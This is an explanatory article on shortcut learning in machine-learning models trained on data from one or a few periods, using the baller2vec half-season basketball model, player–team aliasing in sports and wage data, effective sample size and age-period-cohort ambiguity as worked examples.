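# Shortcut learning in data concentrated in a few time periods

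## What a period shortcut is

A period shortcut is a rule that a machine-learning model learns from patterns peculiar to the period its training examples come from. Often the examples all come from a short period, such as one sports season, one recording session or a few years of news. A model that relies on a period shortcut can still score well in testing, because the test examples usually come from the same period.

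In *baller2vec*, Alcorn and Nguyen (2021) trained a model to predict how basketball players and the ball move, using half of the 2015–16 National Basketball Association (NBA) season. The Golden State Warriors attacked so distinctively that year that many fans could probably have recognised them from above, without names or numbers. The model may also have recognised the team from its movement, then used the team to infer who was playing and what they would do next. It would then predict those players well as long as they stayed on that season's team, but it would have learned little about how they would play elsewhere. Alcorn and Nguyen suggest this as a possible explanation for one of their results, but they did not test it.

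### Terms

A *shortcut* is a rule that predicts well on the training data but fails where the accidental pattern it relies on is absent. The rule "A team that shoots this often from long range must be the Warriors" worked fairly well in 2015–16. By April 2025, all thirty NBA teams were taking more three-point shots per game than those Warriors had, so the rule would have identified every team as the Warriors.

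A *confound* is a factor that varies together with what the model should learn, so the model can learn the confound instead. In football, a player's team is a confound for the player's own ability. *Optimising football transfer strategy under budget constraints* (2026) models how players' ratings change from one season to the next, and finds that players in better teams have higher ratings even after allowing for age, position and previous rating. Good teammates may raise a player's rating, or good clubs may sign players who are about to improve. Either way, the rating partly reflects the player's team.

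A *period* is a stretch of time within which conditions stay nearly constant, such as a league season, a block of a brain recording, or a year of news. Its length depends on when conditions change, which matches the calendar only roughly. For example, a new coach in January can split one season into two periods. Data are *temporally clustered* when they come from one or a few periods, so that many examples share the same conditions. This can be hard to notice in a large dataset. A season of player tracking may contain millions of moments but only one set of line-ups.

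An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a model learns to represent a player, team, word or date. The basketball model has twenty numbers for each player. Training adjusts these numbers in whatever way improves the predictions, so they can encode things other than skill. For example, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Modeling Matches as Language* that training a model of South Korean league football to predict which player acts next made the player embeddings reflect team more than playing style. They removed that task from the training.

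A *random split* divides the data into training and test sets without regard to time, so both contain the same periods. If a researcher shuffles ten baseball seasons and sets aside a fifth of the games for testing, the training set will include games from the same week as a given test game, played by nearly the same teams. *Assessing win strength in MLB win prediction models* (2025) identifies this weakness in earlier work on Major League Baseball, where the test seasons almost certainly overlapped the training seasons. A *held-out period* is a whole period used only to choose or test a model, not to train it. Hong and colleagues trained on the 2021 to 2023 seasons, used 2024 for validation and kept 2025 for the final test. *Pre-game paired-comparison modeling of professional League of Legends map outcomes* (2026) trains on the oldest 80% of games and tests on the newest 20%, by which time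 teams have changed players and the publisher has changed the video game itself.

### Shortcut learning in general

Period shortcuts belong to a wider family of behaviours that *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups under the name "shortcut learning". One of its examples is a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible in the scan, and combined that with how common pneumonia was there. Researchers also call such behaviour "spurious correlation", "confounding" or "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was reading the questioner's face. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes these terms. A spurious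 correlation is a link in the data between the answer and a feature irrelevant to the task, and a shortcut arises when a model bases its decisions on that correlation. In causal analysis, a confounder is more narrowly a common cause of both the feature and the answer. The survey also separates correlations that exist in the world (waterbirds do live near water) from those that sampling creates (only the waterbird photographs happen to carry a photographer's signature). Data from a single season of sport combines both kinds, because the players really did play for that team, but the pairing looks permanent only because the sample is so narrow.

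In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) deliberately created a spurious correlation by putting a translucent watermark on 80% of their dog photographs and 20% of their cat photographs, then trained networks to tell the animals apart. The score is the chance that a network rates a random dog photograph as more dog-like than a random cat photograph, so 0.5 is guessing. The networks scored 0.92 on new photographs with the same uneven watermarks, but 0.79 when half the dogs and half the cats had the mark. Networks trained on evenly marked photographs scored 0.89 on both tests, so the animals were no harder to tell apart in the second test. Compared with these networks, the ones trained on uneven watermarks scored about 0.03 higher when the correlation held and 0.10 lower when it didn't. A date or a team can act as a shortcut in the same way as the watermark.

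### Overfitting, distribution shift and shortcuts

Overfitting means fitting the quirks of individual training examples, though people often use the word for any disappointing result on new data. Geirhos and colleagues distinguish it from shortcut learning with a toy problem in which a network must tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A network that memorised the pictures would fail on new ones made the same way, so a random split would reveal the problem. The network instead learned to classify by position. It did well on new pictures of the same kind but dropped to guessing once stars and moons could appear anywhere. A random split could not have revealed this, because every test picture would have followed the same layout. Nothing in the training pictures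 indicated that shape was the intended cue.

The same holds for a season. A model that has memorised particular games will do worse on other games from the same season, but a model that has learned to recognise the Warriors will not, because the Warriors play in those games too. Alcorn and Nguyen describe their own worry as "overfitting to the season". The phrase is apt, although the usual test for overfitting, on held-out games from the same season, will miss the problem.

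*Distribution shift* is any difference between the training data and the data on which someone uses the model. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, follow the standard division of shifts over time into three kinds. Write X for the inputs and Y for the answer:

- In covariate shift the inputs P(X) change while the relation P(Y | X) stays put. Teams take more long shots, say, but a shot from a given spot goes in as often as before.
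- In label shift the answers P(Y) change in frequency, as when draws become more common.
- In concept drift P(Y | X) itself changes, so the same inputs now go with different answers.

These statements describe the data. Whether a model has a shortcut depends on what it uses to make predictions, and a model without one can still lose accuracy when the world changes.

German football supplies a clean example. Schank, Voigt and Orthey (2024), in *During and after COVID-19*, studied eight seasons of the Bundesliga, the country's top division, in which home teams won about 45% of matches and away teams about 30%. In spring 2020 the pandemic shut spectators out for the last nine matchdays of the season, and the home advantage disappeared. Away wins outnumbered home wins by 12 percentage points. A forecasting model that had learned from earlier seasons that home teams win more often would have done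 badly that spring, yet it had learned nothing false. The advantage was real, and by the following season it was back near its old level, even though most matches still had no crowd. (Schank and colleagues think teams may have got used to empty stadiums. They also allow that the lockdown in general, more than the missing spectators, caused the dip.)

If the model had trained on only those nine matchdays, a total of 81 matches, it would have learned that playing away is an advantage. Testing it on a random split of those matches would have tended to confirm this, but the next season's results would have contradicted it. The same unusual spring is therefore a distribution shift for a model trained on other periods, and the source of a shortcut for a model trained only on that spring.

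A drop in accuracy on later data therefore does not by itself show that a classifier learned a shortcut. *SEROA* (2026) reports on three classifiers that identify online services from encrypted network traffic. With a random split, all three scored above 90% on macro-F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms and counts every class equally. When the test traffic came from later than the training traffic, they scored roughly 75%. The classifiers may have relied on patterns that happened to hold only in the training weeks, or the services may have changed how they send data. Measurements of the traffic confirm that its features drifted, so the second explanation accounts for at least part of the drop, but the measurements do not show how much is due to each. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) notes that random and temporal splits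 "answer different questions". It adds that a dataset taken at a single moment cannot show drift, however it is split.

Shifts and shortcuts often occur together, because a shortcut stops working when the data shift. One of Holzinger and Colletti's datasets consists of American high-school portraits from 1905 to 2013, which a network must sort by sex. Hairstyles and clothing are strong cues within a decade but change from one decade to the next. Across their three datasets, the kinds of models that exploit sharp local details were the most accurate within the training period and lost accuracy fastest afterwards. This would be expected if many of the most useful cues were specific to the period, but it is weaker evidence than an experiment like the watermark one, where the researchers controlled the cue.

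### The intended use decides what counts as spurious

In statistics, a correlation between two things is spurious if there is no causal link between them. That definition is too strict for prediction. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and the brightness of the night. Moonlight does not move the sea, but the phase of the moon affects both, so the brightness of the night helps predict the tide. Of the 287 machine-learning papers on spurious correlations that they reviewed, only 12 used a causal definition. The most common standard, used in 126, was whether a correlation generalises to unseen data. Bell and Wang found that researchers rarely specify which unseen data they mean, though no correlation holds in every imaginable setting. They argue that whether a correlation counts as spurious usually depends on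 the intention of the person who builds or uses the model.

Whether a period pattern causes a problem depends on what the model is used for. Suppose a model recognises a team from its tactics and bases its predictions about the players on that. This is harmless and probably helpful for predicting next week's match, when the coach and line-ups are the same and each player is still with the team from the training data. But a club that wants to sign one of the players needs to separate the player's effect from the team's. *EventGPT* (2025) notes that embeddings help answer who a player is, while a transfer depends on what that player would do in a different team with a different role.

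Hong and colleagues compared two forecasts of how much 40 footballers who had changed clubs would contribute to their new teams. They measured contribution by how much a player's actions raised the chance of scoring or lowered the chance of conceding. The first forecast carried over the previous season's figure, correcting only for playing time, and missed by 1.84 on average, when the typical player's actual total was 4.71. The second simulated the player's actions in the new line-up and missed by 1.25. For the left back Jinsu Kim, the first forecast was 7.00, the second was 11.63, and the actual total was 11.07. Past figures seem to partly reflect a player's old team. But the comparison covers only players who moved, and form also varies from year to year for players who stay, so the team cannot account for all of the error.

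Rating a player apart from any team requires still more. *From Metrics to Decisions in NBA Analytics* (Zhou and Guan, 2026) lists treating "observed contribution" as fixed ability among the common failures of basketball models. It distinguishes a player's past contribution, near-term performance in the same setting, portable skill and contribution after a specified change of team, and calls for a separate check of each. A good score on the near-term forecast is weak evidence that a model measures portable skill. Using a model in another year raises a similar difficulty, since leagues revise their rules and data providers revise their definitions, which can change what a recorded number means.

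A harmless use of a model can also become damaging without any change to the model. The forecaster that did well every week until the trading deadline has a different task the week after, when some of its players have new teammates. Its old test score came from a random split of the earlier games, so it doesn't reflect the trades.

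## How clustering makes separate causes look like one

A trade puts the same player on a different team, which gives evidence of how much the player's earlier output depended on the old team. Few trades happen in a single season, so one season's data may fit several explanations of why a player did well that lead to different predictions about what would happen if the player left.

### Players, teams and eras

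A simple model treats a player's output as a sum:

output = player effect + team-system effect + era effect + noise

The player effect is what the player would contribute in any team. The team-system effect is whatever raises or lowers every team member's output by the same amount, such as good coaching. The era effect does the same for the whole league, for example through a rule change. Noise is everything else.

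Suppose nobody changes team. Add some number c to a team's system effect, and subtract c from the effect of each of its players. The c cancels in every sum:

(player − c) + (team + c) = player + team

Every prediction stays the same, so the model's error does too. More games with the same line-ups would make the estimate of the sum more precise but wouldn't help divide it. Two explanations fit the data equally well because their factors never vary separately, which is called *aliasing*.

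Imagine two teams of two players each, in one season and without noise. Team A's players produce 12 and 10, and team B's produce 8 and 6. One solution gives the credit to A's system, and another gives it to A's players:

| | Strong system | Strong players |
|---|---|---|
| Team A's system effect | +4 | 0 |
| Team A's player effects | 8 and 6 | 12 and 10 |
| Team B's system effect | 0 | 0 |
| Team B's player effects | 8 and 6 | 8 and 6 |
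| Predicted output of A's first player at A | 12 | 12 |
| Predicted output of the same player at B | 8 | 12 |

Both solutions fit all four outputs exactly, but one transfer distinguishes them. If A's first player joins B, the strong-system solution predicts an output of 8 and the strong-players solution predicts 12. A result in between would be just as useful. If the player produced 9 at B, A's system would add 3 more to a player's output than B's, and the model could then predict that A's second player would produce 7 at B. If outputs are noisy, a single transfer gives only a rough answer, because the player may have had a bad year.

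### Links between teams and between eras

Labour economists have the same problem with wages. A firm's average wage may be high because the firm pays everyone well, or because it employs people who would earn well anywhere. *A Users' Guide to Uncovering Worker and Firm Effects* (Bonhomme, Lamadon and Manresa, 2026) explains the standard model, in which the logarithm of a wage is the sum of a worker effect, a firm effect, measured factors such as experience, and noise. If no worker ever joins or leaves a firm, economists cannot use the data to separate the firm's effect from the effects of its workers.

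When workers do move, the model can compare two firms that have never exchanged a worker by comparing each with a third. Suppose that players who go from team A to team C lose 3 points on average, and players who go from B to C lose 1. A's system is then worth 2 points more than B's. The method works only for teams connected by a chain of moves.

In United States earnings data for 2007 to 2013 that Bonhomme and colleagues cite, differences between firms made up 39% of the variance in log earnings, but firm effects accounted for only 10% of the variance. The rest of the difference between firms arose because they employed different workers, and higher-earning workers tended to work at higher-paying firms.

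*Optimal Estimation of Two-Way Effects under Limited Mobility* (2025) describes estimation as fragile when removing a few movers would break the chain of connections between firms. The resulting noise makes firms look more different from one another than they are, and it hides some of the tendency of high earners to work at high-paying firms. Within one football season, the comparison between two clubs may depend entirely on two or three transfers.

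The chains also rely on effects adding up. Huang, Lamadon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Firm Effects Add Up?* with wage data from the Italian region of Veneto. On average, 90% of the weight in a comparison of two firms fell on chains that passed through firms in other industries. Different chains between the same two firms also produced significantly different estimates, which would not happen if every firm added a fixed amount to everyone's pay.

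In a similar case from sport, the hockey forward Bernie Nicholls scored 78 points in 1987–88 and 150 the next season, when he played with Wayne Gretzky, one of the highest scorers in the sport's history. An additive model could explain the jump only by raising its estimate of the whole team's effect, though playing with Gretzky may not have helped every teammate equally. A transfer is therefore good evidence about how that player performs on those two teams, but weaker evidence about anyone else.

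Adding team effects can change player ratings substantially. In *Estimating Player Contribution in Hockey with Regularized Logistic Regression* (2012), many players who stood out in a model without team effects had their ratings drop to zero when team effects were added, while the goaltender Dwayne Roloson's rating rose from zero to strongly positive. *Estimating an NBA player's impact on his team's chances of winning* (2016) reports clearly negative team effects for the Milwaukee Bucks and Sacramento Kings, and a clearly positive one for the San Antonio Spurs. Without team effects, the model would have tended to underrate good players on bad teams.

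The hockey ratings come from a method that pulls uncertain effects towards zero. Methods of this kind always return an estimate, even when the data don't determine one. *Mixed-Effects Methods for Search and Matching Research* (2023) recommends such a method for wage data because it does not depend on chains of movers, but notes that it biases estimates towards the average. In the two-team example, suppose we measure every output from the overall average of 9 and choose the exact fit whose effects have the smallest sum of squares. A's system then gets +1.33, B's gets −1.33, and the model predicts that A's first player would produce 9.33 at B. That number comes from the preference for small effects, and the data support 8 or 12 equally well.

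The era effect raises the same difficulty for the league as a whole. It affects all scoring in a season, so data from that season alone can't distinguish an easy year for scoring from a talented generation of players. Berry, Reese and Larkey (1999) give an example in *Bridging Different Eras in Sports*. If hockey teams averaged 3 goals a game in 1950 and 4 in 1990, either scoring became easier or the attackers became better.

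A second season helps only if some players appear in both. Berry and colleagues used the overlapping careers of 1,136 hockey forwards to connect the seasons from 1948 to 1996. If two players' careers did not overlap, a chain of players with overlapping careers can still connect their seasons. Berry and colleagues applied the same method to golf and estimated that better equipment and courses had lowered scores by about one shot per round over forty years, apart from any improvement in the golfers.

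### Effective sample size

The number of rows in a dataset says little about how well it can separate such effects. The *effective sample size* is the number of independent examples that would give an equally precise estimate. For an average over equal-sized clusters it is

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

where n is the number of examples, m is the number in each cluster and r is the correlation between two examples from the same cluster. If r is 0, clustering costs nothing. If r is 1, all the examples in a cluster repeat the same information, and the formula gives the number of clusters.

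When clusters are large, even a weak correlation within them greatly reduces the effective sample size. With 10,000 examples in ten clusters of 1,000 and a correlation of only 0.05, the effective sample size is about 196. Collecting more examples from the same ten clusters would barely help, because the effective sample size can't exceed 10/0.05, or 200. Spreading the same 10,000 examples over a hundred clusters would raise it to about 1,680.

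A period provides only one independent observation of any factor that stays constant throughout it, however many rows of data it contains. For example, half a season of basketball tracking data, as in *baller2vec*, provides one observation of that year's rules and style of play. It provides about thirty observations of team systems, one per team, if no team changes its system during the season.

Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2025) measured how much harm clustering does in *Exploring the difficulty of estimating win probability*. Analysts of American football often train a model to estimate a team's chance of winning from the state of play. Every play in a game is labelled with the game's final result, so the labels come in clusters. The true chance is unknown in real football, so Brill and colleagues invented a simpler game in which they could calculate it. The ball starts in the middle of a very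 short field, and each play moves it one step left or right at random. When the ball reaches an end, one of the teams scores a point and the ball returns to the middle. The game lasts 56 plays, and a coin toss decides a tie.

Researchers simulated 4,101 games, to match a real dataset covering 16 years, and trained XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees. They then varied how many plays came from each game while keeping the total number of rows the same. The model became less accurate as more plays shared a result. Training on the full dataset of 4,101 games gave the same accuracy as training on only 56% as many independent plays. The figure fell to 31% with half as many games and rose to 84% with twice as many. Analysts who train only on recent seasons to avoid old rules and tactics therefore lose more than the row count suggests.

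Clustering also made the model's estimates look more precise than they were. Brill and colleagues calculated 90% confidence intervals by retraining the model on random resamples of the data. When they resampled individual plays, as if they were independent, the intervals contained the true chance of winning only 60% of the time. Resampling whole games raised this to 71%, and resampling the plays within each game as well raised it to 76%. To reach 90%, they had to cut the number of games drawn in each resample to about a third, which made the intervals 6.3 percentage points wide on average.

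The 56% is still far higher than the formula would give for the simplest question, how often the first team wins. For that question, the 56 plays in a game share one result and count as a single observation, which is less than 2% of the rows. The model did better because plays within a game differ in score, time and field position, which helps it learn how these relate to winning. A factor that never varies within the cluster provides no such help. The simulated games also all followed the same rules, so the study measures the effect of sharing a result within a game, but not any further effect of sharing a season.

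### Which explanation training selects

Ordinary training minimises the average error, which is the same for two explanations that fit equally well. Which one the model learns then depends on how training proceeds.

In the two-team example, suppose a computer starts with every effect at zero and repeatedly adjusts the effects in small steps to reduce the error. Fitting each output changes one player's effect and the team's effect, so the team's effect receives adjustments from both players. The process ends at the 9.33 solution described above. The team effect's share grows with squad size. With 15 players, the process assigns fifteen sixteenths of the difference between the squad's average and the league's to the team effect, even if the players are entirely responsible for that difference.

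Neural networks are more complicated, but *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports a similar pattern in an approximation that makes their training easier to analyse. Shortcuts associated with larger clusters of data were faster to learn and contributed more to the final output. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, under a related approximation, that a network initially learns a spurious feature faster than the intended one if the spurious feature is strong and common enough.

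Networks also tend to rely on simple features over complex ones. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues in which each picture combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a vehicle. One class always paired a 0 with a car, and the other always paired a 1 with a truck. Either half was enough to identify the class, so the two were perfectly aliased. Every network relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the vehicle made no difference to its predictions. Using larger networks or several standard methods for improving generalisation did not change this.

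LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove a related result for a small network in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. The correct answer depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither input is informative alone. A third input usually matches the answer and works as a shortcut. The network learns the shortcut first, and its reliance on the shortcut grows exponentially. Once the network classifies most examples correctly and confidently, those examples produce little error, so training slows before the network has learned the correct rule. Accuracy approaches 100% where the shortcut works and 0% where it fails, even with enough data for the network to learn the rule if there were no shortcut.

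The proof assumes that examples contradicting the shortcut are very rare. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that when these examples make up a fixed share of the data, the network eventually learns the correct rule but also keeps the shortcut. A season in which almost nobody changes team is closer to the case the proof covers.

Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* that training in larger steps made networks rely less on shortcuts. Larger steps make a network more confident early on, while it still follows the shortcut. Its confident mistakes on examples that contradict the shortcut then dominate the error and push it towards the intended feature. In their image experiments with controlled shortcuts, such examples made up as little as 2.5% of the training data. Fully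 aliased data contain none, so larger steps would not help.

The training algorithm also affects which features a network learns. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares standard training with Muon, an algorithm that learns different features at more even rates. On pictures of digits with one misleading pixel, standard training did better when the pixel was faint, because the digit was then the dominant feature, while Muon did better when the pixel was bright.

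More data can make a network abandon a simple shortcut, but only if the shortcut fits worse than the alternative. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) explain this in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* by treating learning as compression. The learner chooses the rule with the lowest total cost:

cost = complexity of the rule + N × average misfit per example

where N is the number of training examples. With little data, complexity dominates and a crude shortcut wins. As N grows, a more complex rule becomes worthwhile if it fits better. In tests on coloured digits, the theory closely predicted how much data networks needed before they switched from one feature to another, with a correlation of 0.98 across settings.

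If two rules fit equally well, as they do under aliasing, their misfit terms are equal, so the simpler rule scores better at any N. Adding games from another season can change that, because the shortcut may fit them badly, but adding more games from the same season cannot.

More data can also have the opposite effect. In another of their tests, the pictures carried small watermarks that showed which of several sources they came from and helped to predict the answer. Networks trained on a moderate amount of data relied on the shape of the digit, but those trained on more data relied on the watermarks, because it had become worthwhile to learn the many different ones. A large dataset from a few seasons might similarly make it worthwhile for a model to learn the habits of each team in each year.

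These experiments used images and artificial data, so they do not establish that a team is always easier to learn than its players. The team seems likely to be easier when the inputs show all the players at once, because its formation is visible at every moment, while one player's habits may only become clear over many games.

### Age, year and birth year

Transfers can separate players from teams, and overlapping careers can connect seasons, but no number of seasons can fully separate the effects of a player's age, the calendar year and the player's birth year. The three are always related:

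age = year − birth year

Bell (2020) works through the consequence in *Age Period Cohort analysis*, with health as the outcome. The same reasoning applies to sport. Suppose that output rises by 1 with each year of age, each calendar year and each later year of birth. Since age plus birth year equals the calendar year, this is the same as a rise of 2 per calendar year with no effect of age or birth year, or a rise of 2 per year of age and 2 per year of birth with no effect of calendar year. In general, adding the same number to the age and birth-year effects and subtracting it from the calendar-year effect leaves every prediction unchanged.

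The problem is worse in data from a single season, because the year is constant and older players are always those born earlier. With more seasons, any two of age, year and birth year can vary separately, but those two determine the third. A transfer could separate the causes in the two-team example, but a player who is 25 in 1990 must have been born in 1965.

The ambiguity matters for questions about eras. Suppose a time machine took a 25-year-old player from 1950 to 1990. If each calendar year adds 2 to output and nothing else matters, the player's output would rise by 80. If only age and birth year matter, it would not change. The two models fit every real season equally well.

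This problem affects only the straight-line parts of the effects. A sudden change, such as a jump in scoring in one year, can still be identified, and so can the curvature of an ageing pattern, but not the age at which it peaks. Suppose output falls by 0.1 times the square of the distance from age 27. Adding a straight-line rise of 0.2 per year of age moves the peak to 28, and the fit stays the same if 0.2 per year is subtracted from the year effect and added to the birth-year effect. *Modelling Athletic Ageing Relative to an Estimated Performance Envelope* (2026) describes a similar ambiguity for individual athletes. If performance changes along a straight line, higher ability looks the same as a different timing of the change. The two can be distinguished only if performance follows a curve.

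The model of Berry and colleagues has effects for player, year and age. The player effects can absorb a trend in birth year, so if everyone ages in the same way, the data cannot separate the linear trends in birth year, calendar year and age. Their full model lets players age at different rates, in a form specified in advance, and this and other prior assumptions help to choose between trends that fit equally well. They tested the method on simulated careers with known trends and found no systematic bias. This is good evidence for the method if real careers follow the assumed form, but a simulation cannot show whether they do.

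Researchers can add information from outside the three variables. *Drift or Immaturity?* (2026) compares groups of the same age and birth period that experience different conditions, such as larger or smaller changes in house prices. This comparison can isolate the effect of those conditions, but not a steady trend common to every group. In sport, a rule that only some leagues adopt would allow the same kind of comparison.

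Another option is to assume the direction of each trend. *Digital exclusion among middle-aged and older adults in China* (2026) assumes that exclusion from digital technology rises with age, falls over time and is lower among people born later, then reports the range of trends that remains possible. If none of the three effects in the sporting example is negative, the age effect must lie between 0 and 2 per year, and data from more seasons would not narrow that range.

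## A basketball model trained on half a season

In 2021 Alcorn and Nguyen trained baller2vec on millions of short basketball sequences, all from the same half-season. Few players changed teams in that period and no new season began, the two things that could have helped the model distinguish a player from his team.

### How the model works

baller2vec is a Transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models. A language model predicts the next word from the words before it, and baller2vec predicts each player's next movement from where all ten players and the ball have been. At each moment the network receives an embedding for each player's identity, the player's position on the court, and which half the player's team is attacking. It also receives the position of the ball, including its height, but not the team or the coach.

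Each sequence lasts four seconds and gives five positions per second. Alcorn and Nguyen turned movement into a classification problem by centring a grid of 121 one-foot-wide squares on the player. The network assigns each square a probability of containing the player a fifth of a second later. When a player is about to go round a defender, it can therefore give high probabilities to squares on both the left and the right, whereas a single predicted position might fall in between. A separate model predicts the ball's movement using a three-dimensional grid of 6,859 cubes.

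### 82 million sequences, one half-season

The data cover 631 games from the 2015–16 NBA season, with all 30 teams and 450 players. Alcorn and Nguyen used 569 games for training, 30 for validation and 32 for testing. A training sequence can start at any of the 25 frames that the cameras recorded each second, and can be turned through 180 degrees, because it is arbitrary which basket a team attacks. This gives

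569 games × 2,880 seconds × 25 starting points × 2 directions ≈ 82 million sequences

Two sequences that start one frame apart overlap by 99%, and a rotated copy of a sequence shows the same play. Without overlaps or rotations, the training games contain about 410,000 four-second sequences. Even these are far from independent, because each team appears in only about 38 training games, mostly with the same players.

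By their own count, Alcorn and Nguyen had about 800 times as many sequences as earlier work. *Where Will They Go?* (Felsen, Lucey and Ganguly, 2018) presented one of the earlier models. According to Alcorn's slides on the paper, its dataset had only 95,002 twelve-second sequences, but they came from 1,247 games, about twice as many as baller2vec had. Those games were also all from 2015–16.

### What the names added

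Alcorn and Nguyen measured accuracy by the average negative log-likelihood. For each movement, they calculated minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model had given to the correct square. A probability of 1 scores 0, a probability of 0.5 scores 0.69, and a probability of 0.1 scores 2.30, so lower is better. Converting the average back into a probability gives a typical value, the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct squares.

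To find out how much the players' identities mattered, the researchers trained versions of the model that used the same generic embedding for every player. They also trained a version that received data on only one player at a time.

| Prediction | Input | Average score | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | One unnamed player | 0.628 | 53% |
| Players | Ten unnamed players | 0.515 | 60% |
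| Players | Ten named players | 0.492 | 61% |
| Ball | Ten unnamed players | 2.670 | 6.9% |
| Ball | Ten named players | 2.598 | 7.4% |

Adding the other nine players improved the score by 0.113, compared with only 0.023 for adding player identities. NBA players differ greatly in skill and style, so identities could plausibly have helped more. Felsen and colleagues' model had done slightly worse with identities than without. Alcorn and Nguyen suspected this was because the model's procedure for arranging players by role destroyed information about who they were.

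Alcorn and Nguyen also tested the finished model on sequences in which they had replaced the players with random ones but left the movements unchanged. The score worsened from 0.492 to 0.522, which shows that the model used the names. That is slightly worse than the 0.515 of the model without names, but the difference may be noise, because the test sequences came from only 32 games and the scores have no margins of error.

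The swap doesn't show what the model used the names for. A random replacement can change a player's skill, height, position and team at once. It may put a centre's name on a point guard, and it mixes players from teams that never play each other. If the embeddings recorded only each player's position or only their team, random names would still have made the predictions worse.

### Generic movement or a recognisable line-up

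Alcorn and Nguyen offered two possible explanations for the small gain from names. One is that most movement in basketball is generic. Players run into open space, and defenders move towards the ball or the player they are guarding. The other is that a player's location suggests a position, such as centre or guard, and players in the same position tend to have similar skills.

Another of their results fits this explanation. When the model had to predict movement from the first frame alone, its score was 1.67, which corresponds to a typical probability of 19%. A single frame shows where players are but not how fast they are going. Over a fifth of a second, players mostly keep moving in the same direction, whoever they are, so names can add little to the prediction. Names might add more to a prediction several seconds ahead, which depends more on what a player decides to do.

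The other explanation is that the model can infer who is playing by recognising the team, as with the Warriors, who broke the record for three-pointers made in a regular season by 15.4% that year. Players' names would then add little new information.

Alcorn and Nguyen combine this with a second concern, that a player's identity may be "entangled with season-specific factors" such as the roster or coach. Inferring identity from movement would explain why the model without names did so well, whereas entanglement would affect the embeddings of the model with names. Stephen Curry's embedding, for example, could reflect both how he plays and how the Warriors played around him.

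The design of baller2vec makes entanglement likely. Alcorn and Nguyen left out team identity because a team consists of players and a coach, and they said that coaches did not vary in the data. If the data had covered several seasons, they would have included the coach as an input. Without a team or coach input, the model can account for a coach's system only through the player embeddings or patterns in the movement. As in the two-team example, moving credit from the team to its players leaves the predictions unchanged.

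The test games could not show whether the model had learned a player's style or his team, because they came from the same half-season as the training games. An embedding that encodes "a guard who shoots from long range" may predict those games no better than one that encodes "a guard on this year's Warriors". Alcorn and Nguyen did not measure how much the embeddings encode either one.

The embeddings contain more than team membership. In the ball model, Russell Westbrook's nearest neighbour was Derrick Rose, another athletic point guard, and Pau Gasol's was his brother Marc, another tall centre with a good shot. Westbrook and Rose played for different teams that season, as did the Gasols. But these are selected examples, and each pair shares a position, so they don't show how much individual style the embeddings captured.

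### Recognising teams and players from movement

Four years before baller2vec, *Learning Person Trajectory Representations for Team Activity Analysis* (Mehrasa, Zhong and colleagues, 2017) showed that a network can recognise NBA teams from movement alone. The data covered 137,176 possessions from 1,076 games of the 2013–14 season. For each possession, the network received up to 16 seconds of positions for the ball and five players. The input left out names and listed the players by their distance from the ball, so their order did not identify them either.

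The network had to choose among 30 teams, so guessing would be right about 3% of the time. Given a single possession, it identified the team correctly about 25% of the time. When Mehrasa and colleagues counted each possession in a game as a vote, accuracy rose to about 95%. Voting works because the wrong answers are spread over many teams. A team has about 64 possessions per game in these data, so at 25% accuracy the correct team receives about 16 votes, while each of the other 29 receives fewer than two on average. An older method based on hand-designed descriptions of the trajectories reached only 5.7% accuracy per possession and 9.1% per game.

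This makes it plausible that baller2vec could recognise teams, although its four-second sequences provide much less evidence than a whole game. It also receives both teams' movements, and even an uncertain guess about the team could help. With 450 players on 30 teams, knowing the team reduces the candidates for each player from 450 to about 15, and the player's position on the court reduces them further.

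Mehrasa and colleagues also divided their games within a single season. Their result shows that a network can recognise a team in other games from that season, but not whether it would recognise the team a year later, with a new coach and different players. Recognition within a season is enough to matter for baller2vec's results.

Players also have recognisable movements, at least when the data show the whole body. Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Identity-Specific Motion Signatures*, collected 4,583 clips of free throws by 120 NBA players. A video network identified the player in 98.6% of test clips. A network of the same type, trained on silhouettes that hid faces and jerseys, reached 98.4%, so this test could not show whether the first network relied on the jersey or on the player's movements.

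Lei and colleagues then divided the clips so that each player wore different jerseys in training and testing. Accuracy fell to 5.3% with the full video, but only to 89.1% with silhouettes. The full video contained all the movement visible in the silhouettes, so the network could have learned to use that movement, but the new split revealed that it had relied mainly on appearance.

baller2vec has much less to work with, because it represents each player as a moving point with no arms or legs. Individual style may be much harder to detect in such data than a team's formation. That would favour recognition by team, although neither study tested it on baller2vec's inputs.

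### An experiment that would decide it

Alcorn and Nguyen predicted that names would help more with data from additional seasons, because the model could no longer exploit fixed line-ups and coaching strategies. More seasons would weaken this shortcut but might not remove it. Line-ups are still fairly stable within each season, and a large enough network could learn to recognise the 2015–16 Warriors and the 2018–19 Warriors separately.

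A larger gain from names would also not confirm the explanation. More seasons usually mean more games for each player, which makes the embeddings more precise whether or not there was a shortcut. The gain could even shrink for a reason unrelated to the shortcut, because a single embedding would have to describe a player at both age 22 and age 32.

A fair test would therefore keep the number of games fixed. Researchers could train one pair of models on games from a single season, and another pair on the same number of games spread over several seasons. In each pair, only one model would be given players' names. All four models would predict games from a later season, and the comparison would include only players who appeared in both training sets. The researchers would measure how much names improved the predictions, separately for players who had changed teams and players who had stayed with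 the same team and coach.

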